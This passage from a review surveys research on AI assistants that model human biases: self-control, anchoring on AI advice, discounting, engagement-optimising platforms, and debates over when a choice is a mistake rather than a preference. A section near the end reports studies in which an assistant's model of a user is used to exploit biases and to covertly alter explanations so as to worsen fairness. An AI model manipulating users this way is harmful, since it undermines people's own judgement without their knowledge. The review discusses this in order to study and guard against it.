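where y* is the action with the highest impulsive reward and ψ is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a dieter can have a doughnut (r₁ = 1, r₂ = −1) or a kale smoothie (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1). The doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie only if ψ is below 2. If they order for tomorrow instead, the impulsive reward shrinks more than the deliberate one. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive process and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders a kale smoothie for tomorrow.

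Peysakhovich simulated such people, with ψ = 5, walking around a grid that contained one doughnut and one smoothie. People who started next to the doughnut ate it, while people who started in the corner detoured around the doughnut to reach the smoothie. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumed a rational planner inferred that these people liked doughnuts, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why those who started nearby ate the doughnut.

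An assistant that relied on this conclusion might offer a doughnut to a dieter who had no snack in front of them. If having no snack is worth 0 to both processes, the offer does harm whether or not the dieter eats the doughnut. With ψ = 5, they eat it and end up with −1 instead of 0. With ψ = 0.5, they resist, but the effort means they end up with −0.5. Using the correct dual-system model, Peysakhovich inferred that only the impulsive process rewards doughnuts. The better advice is then to keep doughnuts out of reach and let the dieter order in advance.

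The correction depends on getting the details of the model right. Peysakhovich tried two versions, which differ in whether the impulsive process takes the person's future self-control into account. In the version where it doesn't, people stay well away from the doughnut. In the version where it does, they pass one step away from it. Applying the first version to people who followed the second led to the same wrong conclusion as the rational model, but applying the second to people who followed the first still gave the right order of preferences.

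The model also assumes that the deliberate process represents what the person really wants. In the second version, people choose the plan that maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the plan's long-run values under the two reward functions. They would behave the same way if V₁ were their true goal and V₂ an interfering sense of duty.

### More time where the AI is likely to be wrong

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, designed a remedy for anchoring on an AI's answer. They describe a person choosing between two answers with a distorted version of Bayes' rule:

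final odds = (odds from the facts)ᵃ × (odds from the AI's answer)ᵇ × (prior odds)ᶜ

All three exponents are 1 for an unbiased person. Anchoring on the AI means b is above 1, and confirmation bias means c is above 1.

Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, so more time should help. But time is limited, and following the AI is a good idea when it is right. Rastogi and colleagues therefore divide the time as follows:

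1. Use the AI's own confidence to sort the cases into low and high confidence.
2. Give each high-confidence case the shortest time allowed.
3. Share the remaining time among the low-confidence cases.

They prove that this is the best division if extra time never makes decisions worse in low-confidence cases and never makes them better in high-confidence cases. This assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

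In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students had passed a course while shown an AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. People disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The 95% interval for the trend, 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second, only just excludes zero.

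The second experiment, with 479 people, tested the rule itself. The AI lacked three of the ten facts that people could see about each student, so people had a chance to improve on its predictions. The groups with AI help had 17.5 seconds per case on average. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Group | All cases | Low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
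| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low and 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Changing the timing alone helped very little. Adding the confidence label recovered some of the accuracy that people had lost by following wrong advice, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy over all cases. No group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label may have produced all of this gain. Without the label, the new timing may even have done harm. People given only the new timing agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the other groups without the label. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people came to distrust the AI because they got extra time only for its low-confidence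 predictions.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that the participants may not have been biased at all. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but it was only 58% accurate in the first experiment's test. Someone who believes the 85% figure and initially considers both answers equally likely should follow the AI unless the facts favour the opposite answer by more than 5.7 to 1. If they knew the true figure, that threshold would be 1.4 to 1. An observer who uses the true figure would therefore infer an anchoring exponent b of about 5 for a rational person who trusted the researchers.

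Collins also points out that the groups that followed wrong advice less often followed right advice less often too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues add that, in the same review, the combination did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI. Extra time is therefore most promising where the user knows something that the AI doesn't.

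### Offsetting the anchor left by earlier cases

People can also anchor on their own recent decisions. An admissions officer who has just rejected ten weak applicants may judge the eleventh differently from one who has just read ten strong files. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, estimate this influence and try to offset it:

1. They train a classifier to predict the correct decision from each file alone. It never receives the order of the files, so the order can't affect it.
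2. They estimate how strongly a reviewer is anchored from the number of decisions since the reviewer last accepted someone.
3. After the review, they replace some rejections with the classifier's decision, with a probability that rises with this number.

A second version acts during the review. A neural network predicts the reviewer's next decision from the earlier ones, and the network's internal state serves as the estimate of anchoring. A reinforcement-learning system then picks the next file so as to keep the anchoring low.

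In a dataset of 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers, correcting decisions afterwards raised agreement with the final admissions committee by about 2%. Echterhoff and colleagues considered it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they tested reordering on 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether the product interested them. Reordering raised agreement with the correct answers by about 7%, compared with 3% for simply alternating strong and weak cases and 5% for correcting decisions afterwards.

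The admissions result doesn't show that the method found anchored decisions. The classifier predicted the committee's decisions with 98% accuracy, so copying its answers on almost any set of files would bring reviewers closer to the committee. A fairer test would compare the method with copying the classifier's answers on the same number of randomly chosen rejections.

The measure of bias has a similar weakness. Echterhoff and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between the length of a run of rejections and the next decision, which was −0.25 for admissions. Strict reviewers have longer runs of rejections and accept fewer people, so pooling them with lenient reviewers would produce a negative correlation even if no decision influenced the next.

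Reordering is the more convincing method, because people still made every decision themselves. However, the experiment used the reviewer's star rating as the "correct" answer. A participant who had no interest in a well-reviewed romance novel counted as wrong, although they may have reported their own taste accurately.

### Planning advice around an inferred bias

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe an assistant that starts without knowing either the user's goals or their biases, and infers both while giving advice. It works in four steps:

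1. The assistant suggests an action, y′. Its model assumes that the user has already thought of an action of their own, y, chosen with Boltzmann noise.
2. The model gives the probability that the user switches to the suggestion as σ(β·[Q̂(y′) − Q̂(y)]), where Q̂ is the value of an action as the user sees it, biases included.
3. The assistant observes what the user does and updates its probabilities for the user's goals and biases by Bayes' rule.
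4. It draws many possible users from these probabilities, simulates how each would respond to different suggestions, and gives the advice with the best average result.

A user will usually refuse a good suggestion if pessimism makes it look worse than their own idea. An assistant that doesn't model pessimism would treat repeated refusals as evidence that the user wants something else.

In one test, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant helped simulated users plan a day trip from 100 possible stops. About half of the users would not consider adding a stop more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that models this bias can first suggest a nearby stop that brings a more distant one within range. The assistant identified users' biases with 95% accuracy after two interactions. From about the eleventh interaction, it produced better trips than versions that assumed everyone had this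 bias or that nobody did.

In the other test, simulated shopkeepers decided how much of three products to make. They overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees.

| Type of help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that assumes everyone is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation based on inferred goals | 165.6 |
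| Automation based on the true goals | 187.6 |

Advice that ignored the user's bias gained 52 points over no help, and inferring the bias added another 10. Advice also did better than automation based on inferred goals. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the user's ability to refuse bad suggestions. They acknowledge that this protection fails if a bias leads the user to accept them.

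The main limitation is that the simulated users made decisions as the assistant's model assumed, except for the one bias that varied in each test. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test the effects of errors in the rest of that model, and that a perfect model of a real person is unlikely.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) provides some evidence from human chess players. Suppose one move wins if the player finds a difficult follow-up and loses otherwise, while a simpler move wins half the time. A player who would find the follow-up only 30% of the time should choose the simpler move, even though a chess engine would recommend the other. In simulations and a human study, advice that accounted for how people would play afterwards worked better than engine-style advice when the assistant could step in only rarely. The benefit was clearest for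 weak and average players. When the assistant could step in often, engine-style advice became more competitive, because the assistant could also help with the follow-up.

Interrupting the user also has drawbacks. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models users with biased beliefs and penalizes the assistant each time it helps but not when it stays quiet, so the assistant speaks only when it expects the advice to be worth the interruption.

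### When a simpler model does as well

A more accurate model of the user doesn't always lead to better help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that encourage people to keep working towards a distant goal. For example, a health app might remind someone that their physiotherapy exercises will let them return to a favourite sport. The simulated users discount the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and the paper examines whether the assistant should model them that way. Hyperbolic planning is much harder to compute because the Bellman equation no longer applies.

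In the earlier choice between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 one step later, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 plans to wait for the 10 but gives in once the 6 is within reach. An assistant that models this person with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 predicts that they will wait, so it sends no reminder, even at the moment of temptation. At γ = 0.5, it predicts that they will give in from the start, so it sends some reminders too early but also sends one when the person needs it.

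Moore and colleagues treat a missed reminder as worse than an unnecessary one. They prove that an assistant using an established rule for choosing the discount factor, γ = e^(−k), never misses a necessary intervention in a class of goal-seeking tasks, provided it assumes that its interventions are as effective as possible. But the assistant then sends too many reminders. With k = 1, the rule gives γ = 0.37, and the assistant would intervene even if the smaller reward were only 4, although the person would wait without help in that case. Moore and colleagues derive a higher value of γ with which the assistant still never misses a necessary intervention but sends fewer unnecessary reminders. This value depends only on k, which can be estimated from a questionnaire.

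If the assistant already knows how actions lead to results, a hyperbolic model avoids these unnecessary reminders, which may justify the extra computation when reminders are annoying. When the assistant had to learn how actions lead to results, the exponential models did better, even against hyperbolic models given the person's true k. The hyperbolic models predicted more accurately how much people valued each action but led to more missed interventions. Fixing γ in advance also worked better than learning it from behaviour, especially early on. All of these experiments used small simulated problems.

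These results are consistent with Peysakhovich's. Moore and colleagues' assistant is given the goal and only has to decide when to send a reminder, so a model that errs on the side of caution can work well. Peysakhovich's assistant has to infer the goal, and a wrong model can lead it to promote the opposite of what the person wants.

### Can biased choices be predicted?

Researchers usually build the models described so far one bias at a time. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model trained on a much wider range of behaviour, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models. Those models included a hyperbolic model for choices between sooner and later payments, and a dual-system model for a task that combines planning with habit.

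The simpler models still have an advantage over Centaur for an assistant. A hyperbolic model has separate numbers for the size of a reward, the discount rate and the noise, so a designer can estimate what the person would choose if they discounted less. Centaur predicts the choice without separating these influences.

General-purpose language models may also overestimate how rational people are. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues reported that leading models of the time predicted that people's choices between gambles would follow expected value more closely than they do. Suppose a loss-averse person refuses the earlier bet, which wins 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. An assistant that assumes people accept any bet with a positive expected value could wrongly conclude that the person thinks the odds are poor. Those models are now old, so current ones may do better.

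Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether language models could predict people's biased decisions in conversation, the setting where many assistants operate. A chatbot gave 1,648 people classic decision problems designed to reveal the framing effect, in which wording changes a choice, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is presented as the current arrangement. Before each problem, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings were defined in terms of one another, and remember the details. People showed both biases, and the harder conversation strengthened some of these effects.

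Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each person's choice from their demographic details and the preceding conversation. The results varied between problems, but including the conversation significantly improved accuracy on several. The predictions also reproduced the biases and the effect of the harder conversation. The GPT-4 family did better than GPT-5 and the open-source models, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at predicting people's mistakes.

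Since a model can score well by always predicting the majority choice, Pilli and Nallur also checked whether the predictions matched the pattern of choices across the whole group.

Even a model that predicted a user's choices perfectly wouldn't show how to help them. Suppose it correctly predicts that someone will stay in their current job. They may be avoiding the effort of thinking about a change, or they may value their colleagues. An assistant should perhaps encourage them to look at other jobs in the first case and leave them alone in the second, but the prediction is the same in both. To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to measure its results by some standard other than the predicted choice.

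### Using the same model against the user

A model that shows how to help someone resist temptation also shows when they are easiest to tempt. The dieter with ψ = 3 chooses kale a day ahead but a doughnut on the spot, so a canteen that wanted to sell more doughnuts could stop taking advance orders. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of its user could exploit the user's biases to weaken the user's control. If their method used a seller's commission in place of the user's reward, the same planning procedure would find ways to sell to the user.

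*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trained models of how people combine an AI's recommendations and explanations with their own judgement, then used these models to alter the explanations shown to people. Explanations altered to improve people's decisions did so significantly in most tasks, while those altered to increase bias against a protected group made decisions significantly less fair.

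People generally didn't notice anything wrong with the altered explanations, so telling users to be vigilant would be a weak safeguard. An outside auditor would have a better chance of detecting the manipulation by comparing the explanations users see with how the AI actually reached its recommendations. But this audit would also flag the helpful alterations. To distinguish helpful alterations from manipulative ones, the auditor would have to know what the system was trying to achieve and measure how people's decisions changed.

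## When should a choice count as a mistake rather than a preference?

An assistant that steers people away from mistakes needs a standard for what counts as one. Nadia, for example, opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for a few minutes, and is still scrolling at midnight. In the morning she is tired and wishes she had stopped. A system that learned from her behaviour would infer that she likes late-night videos, while one that learned from her regret would infer that she wanted to sleep. Since behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, the designers need a normative assumption about whether to trust her behaviour or her regret.

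### Clear errors and disputed ones

Some errors are easy to identify. Horter and colleagues give a famous example from Tversky and Kahneman's research in 1983. People read about Linda, who is 31, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It is a clear error because the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. (Someone who took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist" would have answered a different question, perhaps sensibly.)

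A choice can also clearly be a mistake when nobody disputes the goal. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though we can safely assume they would rather pay less. The choice would no longer be a clear mistake if a customer knew about the cheaper tariff but stayed with a local firm out of loyalty.

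In a 2016 paper, the economist Douglas Bernheim distinguishes mistakes from preferences by separating direct judgements, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about ways to get them. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She can choose a yellow box, which holds pears, or a red box, which holds apples. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Only her indirect judgement, about which box to pick, is wrong. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found faults only in indirect judgements.

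Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. In one version of the Allais paradox, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both gambles in each pair, so they can't justify the switch. On the other tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, therefore rules out this pattern.

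The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed axioms for the theory, at first made the common choices himself. After laying out the tickets, he decided that his preference for gamble 4 had been an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could have switched to gamble 2 instead, or kept both choices and given up the axiom.

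The philosopher Daniel Hausman, quoted by Infante and colleagues, lists myopia, status quo bias and conformity among the flaws that distort preferences. But people who act this way might describe their behaviour as living for today, loyalty to an employer or respect for their community. If they understand the consequences, an observer who calls their behaviour a bias is disagreeing with their values.

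### Letting the informed and reflective self decide

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls trying to work out what people would choose under these conditions "preference purification". The resulting preference is close to what this field calls a deliberative preference, except that it also requires complete self-control.

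Thaler and Sunstein use this standard to defend libertarian paternalism. In their best-known example, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take the most prominent food. She can nudge them towards fruit by putting it at the front and the cake at the back, while still selling the cake.

Preferences can also be purified by calculation. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for how a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a prospect theory model to choices the patient made earlier in a survey, then replaces the estimates for loss aversion and distorted probabilities with the values that expected utility theory requires. An assistant that followed the same procedure would accept a favourable bet on behalf of someone who had refused it out of loss aversion, which helps that person only if the refusal was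 an overreaction.

By this standard, Nadia's scrolling looks like a mistake, because with full information about the next morning and complete self-control she would presumably have gone to bed. But to conclude that self-control would have sent her to bed, we have to assume that sleep is her goal and the videos are an obstacle to it. If she spends her days caring for other people, midnight may be the only hour she has to herself. In that case, perfect self-control might help her ignore the guilt and keep watching.

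### Respecting choices unless the person misread the situation

Bernheim points out that economists often define mistakes circularly. They identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid this by not assuming true preferences at all. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the time of day, the wording or the default. Where choices conflict, they accept that the answer is unclear. If the value someone puts on an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, we can conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

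One way to infer a person's preferences is to exclude a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for instance through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast. Such a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses in situations they understand. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. We can call this a mistake without a theory of the visitors' deepest values, because they avoid the traffic whenever they notice it.

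Nadia's case is less clear. Suppose she would always choose an early night at noon but always chooses the videos at midnight. One could argue that the noon choice is the better guide because temptation doesn't affect it, or that the midnight choice is better because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices can't settle this. Asking Nadia which choice should count doesn't help either, since she would have to answer in advance, which would be another choice made without the videos in front of her.

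We also can't tell whether a choice is a mistake by counting choices. At every earlier hour of the day she might prefer to sleep at midnight, but midnight may be the only time she actually makes the choice.

Other evidence could show that Nadia's choice to carry on was a mistake. If the app hid the clock and she thought it was still half past eleven, Bernheim and Rangel would discount that choice. If she later says "I didn't notice the time", that is evidence that she misread the situation, but "I wish I had more willpower" is not. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues associated with a drug can disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to what a person prefers. Applying this to Nadia would require evidence that the app affects her in a similar way. They also suggest that an impairment in carrying out a decision might count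 as well as one in understanding it, which would reopen the question of whether failures of self-control are mistakes.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences would appear if the psychological shell around it stopped interfering. They test this idea by imagining a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent. They compare him with SuperReasoner, a version of Joe who has the same feelings but also has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

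SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would help his health. But no known rule of reasoning determines how much pleasure is worth how much health. If his reasoning doesn't settle this, he breaks no principle by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front. A perfect reasoner's choice could therefore depend on the layout too, so Joe's choice needn't come from faulty reasoning.

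Defenders of purification reply that they don't need a hidden agent. If Nadia cares about her health, knows that she needs sleep and regrets most late nights, then going to bed fits her other attitudes better than scrolling does. This reply is reasonable when those attitudes agree but weaker when they conflict, as they would if she also valued her hour alone. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a model with two conflicting selves may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. If Nadia deletes the app every Monday and reinstalls it every Wednesday, the case for treating her scrolling as a lapse is stronger.

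The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options and build a preference only when asked for one. As a sign of this, Ghafouri and colleagues describe people who choose A over B directly but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, and at $7.12 when selling one they had just received. Loss aversion explains the gap but doesn't show which price is right.

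Bernheim finds the idea that people construct their preferences more convincing than the idea that true preferences are stored in the mind. He suggests that people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they need an answer, and that the weights depend on what is prominent at the time. Nadia would then give more weight to the next video at midnight and to her tiredness in the morning, so her regret would depend on the moment as much as her scrolling does.

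A person's state when making a plan can also affect what they plan. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy ones if they decided in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Nadia might likewise set a strict limit on the app after a bad morning and a loose one after a pleasant evening.

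If preferences are constructed, Nadia may have no exact trade-off between videos and sleep for a system to estimate. The system could still learn, for example, that she never wants to be awake at three, whatever her mood. Infante and colleagues also accept that a professional may need to tidy inconsistent choices into a usable model, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody claims that the result was in the person's mind all along.

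### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Platforms face this problem on a large scale, because they have far more data on what people watch than on what they are glad to have watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but measures benefit by engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a forward-looking side, which decides whether to open the app. The model has four quantities:

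- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking side.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side watch the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

A session has two phases. The user first watches the items they want, 1/(1 − q) on average, and gains v − W from each. They then keep watching until an item fails to hook them, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value, and each costs W in lost time. Together,

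expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so Nadia wants to watch five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

| p | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
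| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested these versions would see engagement rise steadily up to p = 5/6 and would choose that value, where Nadia gains nothing. Beyond that point she quits altogether, which would be hard to explain if longer sessions meant happier users. But longer sessions can also come from videos she wants to watch. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, she watches ten videos on average, the same as at p = 5/6, but she wants all of them and her benefit is 10.

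Removing all moreish content would not solve the problem either, because it may also be the content people value most. If v rises from 2 to 2 + p in the same example, Nadia benefits most at p ≈ 0.55, when she watches about 6 videos. Engagement peaks at p ≈ 0.90, when she watches between 14 and 15 and gains nothing. Engagement and benefit can also diverge without any temptation, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

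A platform needs other evidence to tell these cases apart. It could ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. If Nadia wanted five videos and watched eight, the gap of three implies that p = 0.75. The platform shouldn't just minimise this gap, since people who never open the app have no gap. The platform could also survey users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

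Behaviour outside the session and responses to design changes can also help distinguish mistakes from preferences. Longer sessions and fewer visitors suggest that people are staying away to protect themselves. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably no longer watching by choice. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues note that such conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about how each change affects people.

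The model assumes that the forward-looking side's preferences are the real ones, so a platform can't use it to decide whose judgement to trust. Someone who thought Nadia's late videos had value would calculate a different benefit from the same behaviour. The model also assumes that users forecast their own benefit accurately, so in expectation the app never leaves them worse off than staying away. If Nadia underestimated how hard the app was to put down, she might open it at p = 0.9, where the formula gives a benefit of −4.

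### Who sets the standard, and can the person refuse it?

One argument for correcting people is that designers can't avoid influencing them. A cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and Thaler and Sunstein argue that she can't simply give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on her arrangement. Similarly, a video feed has to show something next, and ranking by engagement isn't neutral about Nadia, because it already treats her midnight choices as the ones that count. People also sometimes want to be corrected. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to do what they meant instead of what they literally asked for.

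The case against correcting people's choices concerns control as well as accuracy. Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Infante and colleagues quote, accept many of Thaler and Sunstein's judgements about what is good for people. But they object to using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them because, unlike rational persuasion, this makes a person's actions partly reflect the designer's tactics and not just the person's own evaluation.

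It also matters who decides what counts as a flaw. A designer who dislikes gossip videos could label a taste for them a bias, and a company that profits from viewing time could label regret as noise. Bernheim sees no objective basis for overruling a well-informed person's judgement about what makes their own life good. Infante and colleagues add that welfare economists usually address their advice to an imaginary benevolent planner. If economists addressed citizens instead, they might find that people who know their choices depend on context still want others to respect those choices.

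These objections are stronger against some corrections than others. An app that shows Nadia the time gives her a fact and leaves the decision to her. A reminder that she sets herself applies her own standard, and she can see it working. An app that quietly serves duller videos after eleven may get her to bed just as early, but she can't object to a change she doesn't know about. Intervening is easier to justify when there is stronger evidence that she has misread her situation, but that kind of mistake is also the easiest to correct by telling her.

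Nadia's right to refuse doesn't fully settle whose standard applies, because its effect depends on when she can use it. The system follows her midnight preference if she can dismiss the reminder with one tap at midnight, but her noon preference if she can't change a limit she set at noon. One compromise is to let her change the limit at any time but apply the change from the next day, which protects her plans without making them permanent. This still favours planning over impulse, so she should be able to decline the arrangement altogether.

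Raters who train language models usually have less say. Horter and colleagues, for example, give less weight to labels that look biased, without consulting the rater, on the assumption that a true preference lies behind the biased one. A developer could instead return a doubtful label to the rater and explain the problem. This would resemble the interviews that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker recommend, in which people reconsider their inconsistent choices. A rater who learns why "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller" may correct the answer. If a rater hears the objection to a gentle reply and still prefers it, that is some evidence that the choice was not a mistake.
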